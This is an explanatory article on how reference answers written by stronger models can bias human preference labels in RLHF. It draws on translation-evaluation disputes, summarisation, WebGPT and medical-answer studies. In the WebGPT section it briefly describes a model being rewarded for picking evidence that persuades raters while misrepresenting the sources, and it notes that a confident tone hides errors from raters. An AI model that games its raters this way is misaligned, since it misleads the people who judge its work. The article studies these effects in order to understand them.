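# AI-Written Reference Answers in Human Preference Labelling and the Biases They Introduce

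## How preference labels are collected and where a reference answer enters

Preference labelling means asking people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then training a language model on their choices. It is a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models from programs that continue a text into assistants that follow instructions. The raters are mostly paid contractors, and some answers are hard for them to judge. One remedy is to show them a reference answer from a stronger model than those that wrote the pair. A correct reference can prevent mistakes, but raters may also start judging answers by how closely they resemble the reference. Few studies have measured this effect directly, and most of the evidence comes from related practices, such as human-written references or suggested labels.

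### From two answers to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking which answer a rater judged better. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people are asked to compare answers rather than write them because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The label means only that the rater judged the "chosen" answer better than the other, and both may be wrong.

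*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how the chip company Nvidia collected its preference labels. Each rater read a prompt and two answers, scored each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and then picked one of seven options. Six were scores from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero for a tie. The seventh was that neither answer was valid. Three to five people labelled each pair independently. The team kept the three labels closest to one another and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three labels were −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the team discarded the pair. This rule removed about 10% of pairs. The team removed another 22% because their average label rounded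 to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

This is an agreement filter, a rule that keeps only the pairs, or the labels, on which raters agree. It raised the team's weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise is automatic because the filter removes the disagreements that lower kappa, so the unfiltered figure is a better guide to how hard the labelling is. Individual raters are not fully consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden, and picked the same side in 68% of 75 cases. The sample is small and covers one kind of task, but it suggests that many pairs are close calls, where showing raters an additional text, such as a reference answer, can most easily change their choice.

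Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives an answer a score. It is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number, r. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

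The function σ squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference counts, so adding a hundred points to both answers changes nothing. To fit the model, developers adjust it to make this loss as small as possible over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose a partly trained reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives a 73% probability that a rater will prefer A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training narrows the gap. The size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen, which is 0.27 if the rater chooses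 A and 0.73 if the rater chooses B. A label that contradicts the model's prediction here therefore pushes the scores almost three times as hard as one that confirms it, whether or not the rater was right.

The strength of a preference can also affect training. Wang, Bukharin and their co-workers tried a version of the loss that weights each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the rater called the winner slightly better, better or much better. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, models trained from scratch scored 92.7 with this version and 91.5 with the plain loss. If an aid moves a rater from "slightly better" to "much better", this version triples the pair's weight even though the winner stays the same.

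Once fitted, the reward model scores the language model's answers in place of the raters, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The loss used to fit the reward model does not include what the rater had on screen, so it treats a label given with a stronger model's answer in view the same as a label given without one.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, a method known as direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its formula includes a "reference policy", written π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model from before this training began. The formula uses it to measure how far the new model has moved from that starting point. Despite the similar name, the reference policy is unrelated to a reference answer, and raters never see it. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025), for instance, filters preference pairs with a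 "reference model", without checking them against a reference answer. It computes the log-probability that the starting model assigns to each of the two answers, corrected for length, and keeps the pair if the two values differ by more than a set threshold.

### Why raters need help

The most obvious difficulty is length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Nvidia dataset in which the average answer is 1,695 characters long and the conversation before it 2,638. A rater who reads the conversation and both answers reads about six thousand characters, or about a thousand words of English, for one label. Pairs about code are longer.

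Raters also have to check facts, and in two studies online workers did this less accurately than AI systems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, asked 475 workers to check single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. The workers could search the web, and they were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when their majority vote on each sentence was used. An AI system with a search engine reached 87.7% on the same 1,918 sentences. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found wider gaps on harder material. On questions about long passages, individual participants scored 51.5% and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 80.6%. On graduate-level science the figures were 38.3% and 68.2%. Both studies recruited from a general pool of online workers, so the gaps should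 be smaller for projects that hire by degree or work experience, as Nvidia did for its science and code pairs. A rater who cannot check the content still has to pick an answer, and may reward a confident tone in a wrong one, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Even experts can struggle to judge solutions without a reference answer. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired people with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first wrong step in solutions to competition problems. The experts did not have to solve the problems themselves, but they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, and their work became slower and worse. The team then gave them reference solutions, while still telling them to check every step. It still discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked, because it could not get three experts out of five to agree.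 *Hard2Verify* (2025), a similar benchmark on harder mathematics, also gave its annotators official solutions, and the work took more than 500 hours.

These experts marked one solution at a time instead of choosing between two, and their references came from the published problem sets. Labellers who compare two responses also need a reference, but most prompts sent to a chatbot have no official solution. A stronger model can write an answer to any of them, though that answer won't have been vetted like a published solution.

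### Four ways in for a stronger model's answer

A reference answer is an answer that the rater sees beside the ones being judged, as an aid or a standard, but does not have to judge. A strong-model reference is a reference answer written by a more capable model than those that wrote the answers being judged. The term can cover four quite different practices, and what an outsider can later find out depends on the practice.

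The first is to show the answer to the rater. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method when experts labelled each step of an AI agent's work as helpful, neutral or harmful. Because pilot runs had produced too much disagreement, the experts were given official solutions and the labels that three strong models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) had assigned to the same steps, and were told to verify everything themselves. Two experts working separately then agreed on 89.1% of steps. Their final labels matched those of the three models only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign of independent judgement. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the suggestions may still have influenced the experts. Testing for that would take a second group labelling the same steps without the suggestions, and that group might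 have matched the models only 60% of the time, for example. Seeing the same suggestions may also have raised the agreement between the two experts. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following built around human-written answers, avoided the problem by showing its human raters only the instruction and the two candidate responses.

Each record in a preference dataset usually contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Unless the publisher also releases the reference answer, readers can't tell from the data whether the labellers saw one.

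A developer can also enter the stronger model's answer as one of the two candidates, though it is then not strictly a reference, because it is itself being judged. In the extreme case, there is no rater. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) assigns the labels "chosen" and "rejected" purely by the size of the model that wrote each answer. It tests the idea, from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), that a model can learn from the gap in quality between two answers even when the better one is no better than what the model can already write. The released pair contains the stronger model's full text, so anyone can study its length and style, although the model's name may be missing.

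The reference answer can also serve as a quality bar. The developer discards a pair if both candidates fall short of it, or discards a label that contradicts it. Zheng and colleagues did something similar with the answer key in *ProcessBench*, dropping a solution when its final answer disagreed with the key but the experts had found no faulty step. Such cases came to less than 1%, mostly among Olympiad-level problems. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning, applied the same rule. The rule is sensible when the key is reliable, but if a model's answer replaced the key, it would also delete the cases in which the experts were right and the model was wrong. Some quality bars don't use a reference. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a project on reading text from images, discarded some pairs because both answers scored below 800 out of 1,000. A quality bar's only trace in released data is the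 missing items, which an outsider can detect by comparing the data with the unfiltered pool, if the pool is public.

In the last practice, raters decide when to ask a strong model for help with a pair. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, allowed this but did not let raters hand the labelling over to the model. The preference pair does not record whether the rater consulted a model, so the developer cannot tell which labels involved one unless the rating software keeps logs.

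Of the four, only a stronger model's answer entered as a candidate leaves its text in the pair. For the other three, outsiders depend on published descriptions of the labelling process, which are scarce. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Anchoring and reference bias

Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on a person's later judgement, and there is good reason to expect it in preference labelling. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, lists among the known problems with preference data that preferences depend on context and framing and drift even during labelling. A strong model's answer is also an unusually persuasive anchor, because it is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two experiments with human judges of AI output, notes how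 hard it is to help people who know that the system is usually but not always correct. Jain and colleagues found that workers relied too much on their AI fact-checker when they could see its verdict, confidence and explanation, but not when they saw only its search results and the evidence it had selected.

Being pulled toward an AI's answer does not always make a label worse. Xu and colleagues took 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed participants the model's two likeliest answers with short explanations. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, the 5.3-point rise was not statistically significant, so bad suggestions did no measurable harm. However, participants could see from the two rival answers that the correct one was in doubt, which they could not have seen from a single reference.

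Reference bias is scoring an answer higher or lower than its quality warrants because of how closely it resembles the reference. It can happen even when the reference is correct. Suppose a user asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the original order. The reference gives one line that works, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`. Answer A also works, using a loop that keeps each value only the first time it appears. Answer B gives `list(dict.fromkeys(sorted(items)))`, which removes the duplicates but loses the original order because it sorts the list first. A rater who does not program marks B as better because it is nearly identical to the reference and A looks nothing like it.

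This rater has anchored on the reference, which is a form of reference bias. An LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater, could make the same mistake by matching the text of B to the reference. In either case, the pair goes into training with the broken code as the chosen answer.

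## Translation raters given different references: the dispute of 2016 and 2017

Researchers in machine translation were arguing over reference bias before preference pairs became a standard way to train chatbots. Many of their raters could not read the original language, so evaluation organisers gave them a human translation of each sentence and asked how much of that translation's meaning the machine translation expressed. But most sentences have many correct translations, and a rater may mark down a good one because its wording differs from the reference.

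In the two studies at the centre of the dispute, people wrote the references and raters scored one output at a time. Neither study tested references written by a strong model or choices between two answers, so the findings apply to preference labelling only by analogy.

### Four references for the same hundred sentences

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had 25 people score the same 100 Chinese–English machine translations. The sentences came from a news dataset with four professional translations of each Chinese original. Twenty of the raters were native English speakers, all translators or language researchers, who worked in four groups of five. Each group saw a different human translation, without the Chinese, and scored how much of that translation's meaning the machine output expressed, from 1 ("None") to 5 ("All"). The other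 five raters knew both languages and compared the outputs with the Chinese text.

If the reference has no influence, two raters should agree as often with different references as with the same one. Kappa averaged .197 for raters with the same reference, .163 for raters with different references, and .190 for the bilingual raters. Fomicheva and Specia reported that the gap between .197 and .163 was statistically significant and concluded that references strongly bias raters. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses showed a similar drop, from .373 to .330. These gaps are small, and agreement was poor in every condition.

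The groups also differed in how generously they rated. The table compares their average ratings with BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 1 based on the words and short phrases an output shares with a reference.

| Reference | Average human rating (1 to 5) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

Fomicheva and Specia took the spread in ratings as further evidence of bias, but it does not fit well with the idea that raters reward similar wording. The outputs got their best ratings beside reference 4, which they resembled least, and their worst beside reference 1, which they resembled almost as much as any other reference. Perhaps some references contained more detail for an output to miss, or some groups of raters were harsher.

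Their single-sentence example is more persuasive. The machine translation was "But all this is beyond the control of you", and the group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it an average score of 3.4. The average was 2.0 in the group given "However, you cannot choose yourself", 2.0 in the group given "However, not everything is up to you to decide", and 2.8 in the group given "But you can't choose that".

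Fomicheva and Specia's claim that all four references carry the same message is debatable. "Not everything is up to you" implies that some things are, whereas "all this is beyond your control" does not. A rater who gave a low score in this case was arguably following the instructions, which asked about the meaning of the human translation. Some of what looks like a preference for familiar wording may therefore be a fair response to a slightly inaccurate reference. Telling raters to ignore wording would not remove the effect of such a reference on their scores.

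Fomicheva and Specia picked the 100 sentences, out of 919, for which the outputs' similarity to the four references varied most. This was a sensible way to look for an effect, but the effect is probably smaller on ordinary sentences.

### The statistical reply

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same ratings in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* and found no evidence of bias in them. Their first objection was to the confidence intervals, which indicate how much each average kappa might vary by chance. One common method for calculating these intervals, the bootstrap, draws many random samples from the data, recomputes the average for each, and reports the range that covers, say, 95% of those averages.

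Fomicheva and Specia's code departed from this method in four ways. The intervals it labelled as 99% covered far less than that. It drew only 50 samples, where 1,000 is typical. It sampled pairs of raters without replacement, but the method requires replacement. Each sample held just 20 pairs, although 40 pairs shared a reference and 150 did not. Correcting the first error alone made the two intervals overlap, and they still overlapped after Ma and colleagues corrected all four.

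This removes the support for "strongly biased" but doesn't show that the bias is zero. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is significant, so a better test would calculate an interval for the difference itself. Each rater also belongs to many pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and neither analysis accounts for this.

Ma and colleagues then compared the kappas of individual pairs of raters. The two kappas differed significantly in 13% of comparisons when only one pair shared a reference and in 12% when both did, so sharing a reference seemed to make almost no difference. But with only 100 sentences per kappa, a comparison of two pairs would detect only large effects.

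They objected to the group averages on the grounds that raters differ anyway. The highest and lowest group averages were 0.76 points apart, but in one group the averages of individual raters, who all had the same reference, were up to 0.97 apart. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because each group average covers five people, and averaging cancels out much of the difference between strict and lenient raters. The individual spreads in the four groups were 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97. By a rough calculation, if strictness follows a normal distribution and nothing else affected the ratings, four averages of five such raters would typically span about 0.3 points. The actual span was more than twice that, so the references probably did shift the ratings, though the BLEU figures suggest that shared wording was not the reason.

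### Replacing the reference with a corrected output

A low rating against a reference can mean that the output is bad or only that its wording differs from the reference. To tell these apart, Ma and colleagues made a new reference from each output, so that differences in wording would not distort the ratings. Professional translators saw the source text and the machine's output, but no existing reference, and corrected any errors. Crowd workers then scored every output from 0 to 100 in two separate runs, one with an ordinary reference and one with the corrected version. The team removed unreliable raters, adjusted for how strict each rater was, and averaged at least 15 ratings per output in each run.

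The design works because a corrected version keeps the output's own wording wherever that wording is acceptable. A correct translation is therefore identical to its corrected version, so raters who compare the two have no reason to mark it down, however much it differs from the ordinary reference. A wrong translation that closely resembles the ordinary reference still differs from its corrected version where the error occurs. If raters have reference bias, they should score the unusual but correct translation low in the first run and high in the second, and the wrong but familiar-looking one high in the first and low in the second.

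The same method would help the rater in the earlier example about removing duplicates from a Python list. Answer A, the working loop, would be unchanged in its corrected version, while the corrected version of answer B would no longer contain `sorted`. Someone who cannot program could see that only answer B needed changes.

Scores from the two runs correlated at .885 for the 100 Chinese–English outputs and at .854 for a further 70 from English to Spanish. BLEU scores computed with the ordinary references correlated with the corrected-version scores at only .399 and .588. People who saw an ordinary reference were clearly doing much more than matching words. The Chinese–English result is more impressive because Fomicheva and Specia had picked these same sentences for their varying similarity to the references.

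Each language pair had one clear outlier, a translation that scored high when compared with its corrected version and low when compared with the ordinary reference. In the Chinese–English case, the ordinary reference contained a mistake. In the English–Spanish case, the source was "A straightforward man", the machine wrote "Un hombre sencillo" (a plain man), and the reference was "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues accept both Spanish versions as correct, although they differ in meaning.

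Ma and colleagues reasonably decline to infer a general bias from one case in each set, and they expect mistakes in references to be rare. But these are the two situations to worry about when a strong model writes the reference, because the model may be wrong and many prompts have more than one reasonable reading. How often either would happen depends on the model and the prompts, so two cases in 170 translations are weak evidence about chatbots.

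The high correlations do not rule out some bias. A correlation of .885 leaves about 22% of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other, and without a repeat run using the same references, it is unclear how much of that is ordinary noise. Ma and colleagues also do not report how closely BLEU correlated with the ratings given beside the ordinary reference. A correlation well above .399 would suggest that wording similar to the reference raised a translation's rating.

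Even a small bias could change a preference label. Suppose a rater would score two answers 70 and 68, but the reference lowers the better answer's score by three points. The label would flip, yet a correlation across a hundred outputs of widely varying quality would barely change.

### Changing only the text beside the output

A direct test is to have the same outputs rated once with the source text in view and once with a reference. The organisers of IWSLT, a yearly workshop on translating spoken language, did this with transcripts of TED talks in four language directions. Cettolo, Federico and colleagues (2017) report in *Overview of the IWSLT 2017 Evaluation Campaign* that systems scored about 2 to 16 points lower out of 100 when raters had a reference. The researchers suggest that a reference makes raters more likely to penalise missing content.

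The ranking of the systems changed much less. One exception was Romanian–Italian, where a system from Kyoto University came first when raters saw the source but fell into the third tier when they saw a reference. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) also found broad agreement. Professional translators scored English–German systems against the source and against a text in the target language, and the two sets of scores correlated at .90, though the confidence interval was wide, from .55 to .98.

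If both answers in a preference pair lose ten points, the same one still wins, but a drop that depends on how much each answer resembles the reference could change the winner. Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*, looked for such an uneven drop in the IWSLT data. For two of the language directions, professional translators had corrected the outputs of nine systems on 603 sentences. Bentivogli and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn each output into the nearest of the nine corrected versions, which mostly reflects real errors, and the edits needed to turn it into the reference, which also includes many harmless differences in wording. The table shows how strongly each count correlated with the ratings, first for Dutch–German and then for Romanian–Italian. The figures are negative because outputs that need more edits get lower ratings.

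| Text beside the output | Edits to nearest corrected version | Edits to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −.55, −.53 | −.19, −.21 |
| Reference | −.45, −.45 | −.36, −.36 |

When raters saw a reference, their ratings followed similarity to that reference much more closely and the translators' corrections less closely. Ma and colleagues' study lacked this comparison, which is the best evidence here that a reference biases human ratings towards translations that resemble it. However, the comparison does not show whether raters were influenced by the reference's wording or its content. If a reference omits or adds a phrase, an accurate translation needs more edits to match it, and a rater comparing meanings may also give that translation a lower rating.

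### Rating against the source

The obvious remedy is to show raters the original text instead of a reference, a method known as source-based rating. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft used it to support their claim that their Chinese–English system had equalled professional translators. They say they chose it to avoid reference bias, and cite the lower IWSLT scores as a sign that references influence raters. This method requires every rater to know both languages. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) offers a possible way around this requirement. It found that raters who had the surrounding context but no source text reached results comparable to those of bilingual raters.

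Microsoft's claim was unsound despite its use of source-based rating. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) asked professional translators to choose between the machine's version and a human one, with the source in view. For isolated sentences, the translators chose the machine's version 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a difference that was not significant. For whole documents, they chose the machine's version 37.0% of the time and the human one 52.0%, a significant difference. The translators needed the surrounding text to see some of the machine's mistakes.

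The remedy also suits translation better than chat. A bilingual rater can check a translation against the source text, which contains the meaning the translation has to express. A chat prompt usually contains a question but no answer, so a rater without a reference faces the same difficulty that led developers to offer one.

Reference bias came up again after the 2019 contest at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. WMT's German–English raters scored each translation beside a human reference and rated a system from Facebook about as highly as a second human translation. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, noticed that the system's output was much closer to the reference, with a BLEU score of 35.9 out of 100, compared with 21.9 for the second human translation.

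Toral then showed people the source text of 317 sentences and had them rank the reference, the second human translation and the machine translation. Two professional translators preferred the second human translation to the machine's, one by 46% to 34% and the other by 57% to 35%. They also preferred it to the reference. WMT had apparently used the worse of its two human translations as the reference, and raters may have marked the better one down for differing from it. A reference written by a strong model could likewise lead raters to mark down an answer that improves on it.

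Toral concluded that reference bias seems to have "played a role", but the new evaluation also used different raters and gave them more context. The one new rater who was not a translator preferred the machine's version to the second human translation by 66% to 19%, without using a reference. WMT's original raters were crowd workers and machine translation researchers, so they might have missed the human translation's strengths even without a reference. Toral also rejected a claim that a system had matched human translators from English to Russian, where WMT's raters had not used a reference.

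### When the reference is no longer the best translation

A more accurate translation does not always make a better reference. For *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), Freitag, Grangier and Caswell asked linguists to reword existing German references as heavily as they could. Raters judged the reworded versions slightly less accurate, at 81.8 out of 100 against 85.3. Yet BLEU ranked translation systems more like human raters did when it used the reworded references. Human translations often keep traces of the original's word order, and when they serve as references, BLEU gives higher scores to outputs that do the same.

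Machine translation has since improved so much that the reference may be worse than the output. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used WMT data in which annotators had marked errors in both the human references and the machine outputs. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair.

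Kim and colleagues then deliberately damaged references to test the effect on automatic metrics. They scored each translation once with a clean reference and once with a damaged one. The two strongest metrics, xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, mostly gave higher scores with the clean reference. But when the damage consisted of wrong names, they gave higher scores with the damaged reference in 27% and 23% of cases, respectively.

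The results for wrong names need some caution. chrF, an older metric that counts shared character sequences, scored the damaged references higher in 98% of cases, by an average of 43 points out of 100. Changing a name should reduce the overlap with a correct translation. Such a large rise suggests that GPT-5.5, which produced the damaged references, also changed them in other ways.

A check on naturally occurring errors was also inconclusive for xCOMET-XXL. The metric's average score for error-free translations fell from .961 to .910 when the reference was flawed. But a related metric that does not use the reference fell from .963 to .895 on the same sentences, so those sentences may have been harder to score.

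These are tests of automatic metrics, and LLM judges and human raters may behave differently. When Kim and colleagues showed native speakers the source text and asked them to choose between the clean and damaged references, the speakers preferred the clean version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties. People can evidently spot a bad reference when they have the source and a sound version to compare it with, but a rater given a single strong-model reference has neither the source nor a second version. Kim and colleagues also misdescribe the 2017 study in their survey of earlier work. They present Ma and colleagues as having extended Fomicheva and Specia's finding, which Ma and colleagues had in fact disputed.

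References in translation research are now partly machine-made. For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to edit machine output and planned to do without a human reference for many language pairs. In the accompanying task for automatic metrics, WMT described the remaining references as machine translations that people had edited or that software had selected and reviewed. These references were an optional input for the metrics. Human raters were to see three systems' outputs at once, along with the rest of the document.

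## Summaries, web answers and medical answers: from human-written to model-written references

In translation, human references fell behind machine output only around 2024. Raters already preferred model-written summaries in 2020 and model-written answers to everyday questions in 2021, and by 2025 the best models also outscored physicians on a test of medical advice. A developer who wants the best reference now has good reason to use a model's answer, but a rater who would have written a worse answer alone is poorly equipped to notice its mistakes.

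### Human summaries as candidate and yardstick

The human-written texts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. The OpenAI team showed labellers a post and two summaries and asked which summary was better. Labellers had no reference answer to help them, but they didn't need one because they could check both summaries against the post. Before reading the post, they also wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording.

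The human summary was one of the texts being judged in about 28,000 of the 64,832 comparisons, or 44%. The team also used human summaries to check whether labellers' standards were changing. Most batches included pairs of a human summary and one from an early model, and the team looked for changes in how often labellers chose the human one. That rate stayed roughly constant.

Finally, the team used the human summaries as a baseline, scoring each model by how often labellers preferred its summaries to the human ones. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on preferences, won 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, won 43% of the time. The larger preference-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, won about 65% of the time even after the team adjusted for its longer summaries, which had added about five percentage points.

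Human-written summaries can still be a useful baseline after models have surpassed them. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised models more and more strongly against an early reward model, labellers' preference for the models' summaries over the human ones rose at first and then fell, although the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. This decline was measurable because the human summaries stayed the same, and they did not have to be especially good. A reference that raters use to judge correctness has to meet a higher standard.

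Some of the human references were poor even as summaries. For one set of news articles, the references were bullet-point highlights from news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. Labellers gave these references an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Much of the gap came from length, and after adjusting for it, the opening sentences scored 5.68. The team then read a sample of 143 comparisons and found 20 in which labellers had preferred the opening sentences by at least three points. In 13 of these the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. Labellers caught these faults because they had the article in front of them.

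### Web answers with quoted evidence

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to search the web and answer questions that come with no source text, taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The paper's "references" are passages that the model quotes from web pages to support its own candidate answer, not reference answers.

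People wrote about 6,000 answers using the same web browser as the model, which was trained to imitate them. For the roughly 21,500 comparisons, the team collected pairs of model-written answers. Many of the summarisation pairs had included human texts, but here those texts served mainly as training examples and as a standard for judging the model's answers.

Raters preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that the second figure is less reliable. They removed the model's citations to make the comparison fairer, but its style still differed from that of Reddit users, and many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort answers. The demonstrators used the same tools as the model and worked to very similar criteria, so the 56% figure is better evidence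 that the model could answer as well as people.

The answers included quoted passages because labellers could not realistically research every claim themselves. Checking whether a passage supports a sentence is much easier than finding out whether the sentence is true. Even so, labellers found subtle fabrications hard to spot, so the team did not directly test whether WebGPT made fewer of them than GPT-3. Nakano and colleagues also warn that their method rewards a model for picking passages that labellers will find convincing, even if those passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Raters who are given a strong model's answer as a reference face a similar problem, because a model chose the material they use to check answers.

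### Human references rated as chatbot answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) mixed human references with the output of four models and presented them all to crowd workers as chatbot responses. The references were professional news summaries, Amazon product descriptions and how-to guides from wikiHow. One group of workers only scored each text from 1 to 5. Another first checked it for a list of errors, such as repetition or false statements, and then gave an overall score.

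| Source of the text | Score without error check | Score after error check | Marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 | 4.17% |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 | 5.56% |
| Human reference | 3.62 | 3.50 | 8.33% |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 | 5.00% |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 | 6.94% |

Among the workers who had checked for errors, the references got the lowest overall scores of the five, by a hundredth of a point. Among the other workers they came third. Hosking and colleagues write that the references scored lowest overall, but this is true only of the first group. Still, the datasets treat these texts as the right answers, and they did no better than average against models that were not the strongest of 2023.

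The references also had the highest rate of marked factual errors, but crowd workers are poor judges of this. In a second experiment, which did not include the references, the researchers checked a sample of model outputs themselves. They found factual errors in 20.3% of ordinary outputs, while the crowd workers had marked errors in only 4.3%. When the models were instructed to sound authoritative, the figures were 24.6% and 2.2%, so a confident tone evidently makes mistakes harder to notice. The references might therefore have seemed less accurate partly because their writing was plainer, though nobody tested this.

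Hosking and colleagues also compared the two groups to test for priming, in which an earlier task influences a later judgement. For almost every type of error, overall scores followed the listed errors more closely in the group that had checked for them. The researchers conclude that the checklist changed what people paid attention to when scoring overall.

This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. In the group with the checklist, the same people marked the errors and gave the overall scores, so someone who disliked a text might mark more errors and also score it low. That would produce the closer link without any priming. There are signs that this happened. When the researchers inserted responses to a different prompt, workers marked them as less factual, although being off topic does not make a statement false.

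The average scores avoid this problem because they do not depend on matching one person's two judgements. Workers who had used the checklist rated the references 0.12 points lower on average than the other group did, and rated MPT 30B and Command 6B slightly higher. That fits the priming explanation, but the differences are small and the two groups were different people. If a list of errors can change what raters count as quality, a sample answer probably can too.

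### Physicians editing model answers

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) included an experiment on whether experts can improve a model's answer. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations that OpenAI created with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scores responses using a set of about 48,000 criteria, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. For the experiment, physicians wrote responses to the conversations, either from scratch or by editing a model's response.

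The physicians' edits raised the scores of responses from September 2024 models. Responses that physicians wrote without a model scored lowest. By April 2025 the benefit of editing had disappeared. Without human help, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 equalled or beat the physicians on accuracy, completeness, communication, following instructions and understanding of context. Over roughly the same period, the best OpenAI score on the whole test rose from 0.32, for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, to 0.60, for o3.

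In about seven months, physicians went from improving the model's answers to adding nothing that the test could measure. The test has its own biases, though. GPT-4.1 graded its own answers as well as everyone else's. The Decoder also notes OpenAI's caveat that doctors don't normally write chat-style responses. The long list of criteria favours comprehensive answers, so a doctor's correct two-line reply will fail to meet many of the criteria.

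Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, show how large the difference in length can be. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, directly edited GPT-4o's drafts for others, and told the model what to change in the rest. Answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters and took 52 seconds, while directly edited ones averaged 335 characters and took 28 seconds. Other surgeons in the study, who did not know how each answer was produced, rated both kinds of model-assisted answer as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm.

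However, the surgeons who could directly edit the drafts changed only 34 of the 144. The other 110 "edited" answers were GPT-4o's text with a surgeon's approval, and there was no separate set of unedited drafts to compare against to see what the edits had added. Some edits clearly mattered. For example, a surgeon corrected a draft that told patients no needle goes into the eye during surgery.

One surgeon also left in a recommendation to wait a week before washing one's hair, despite normally telling patients to wait two, because the draft was "not completely wrong". Another thought that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". If a developer collected these answers as expert-approved references, they would contain advice that the experts would not have given. Asking doctors to approve a model's answer is quick, but it is a weaker check than asking them to write their own and comparing the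 two.

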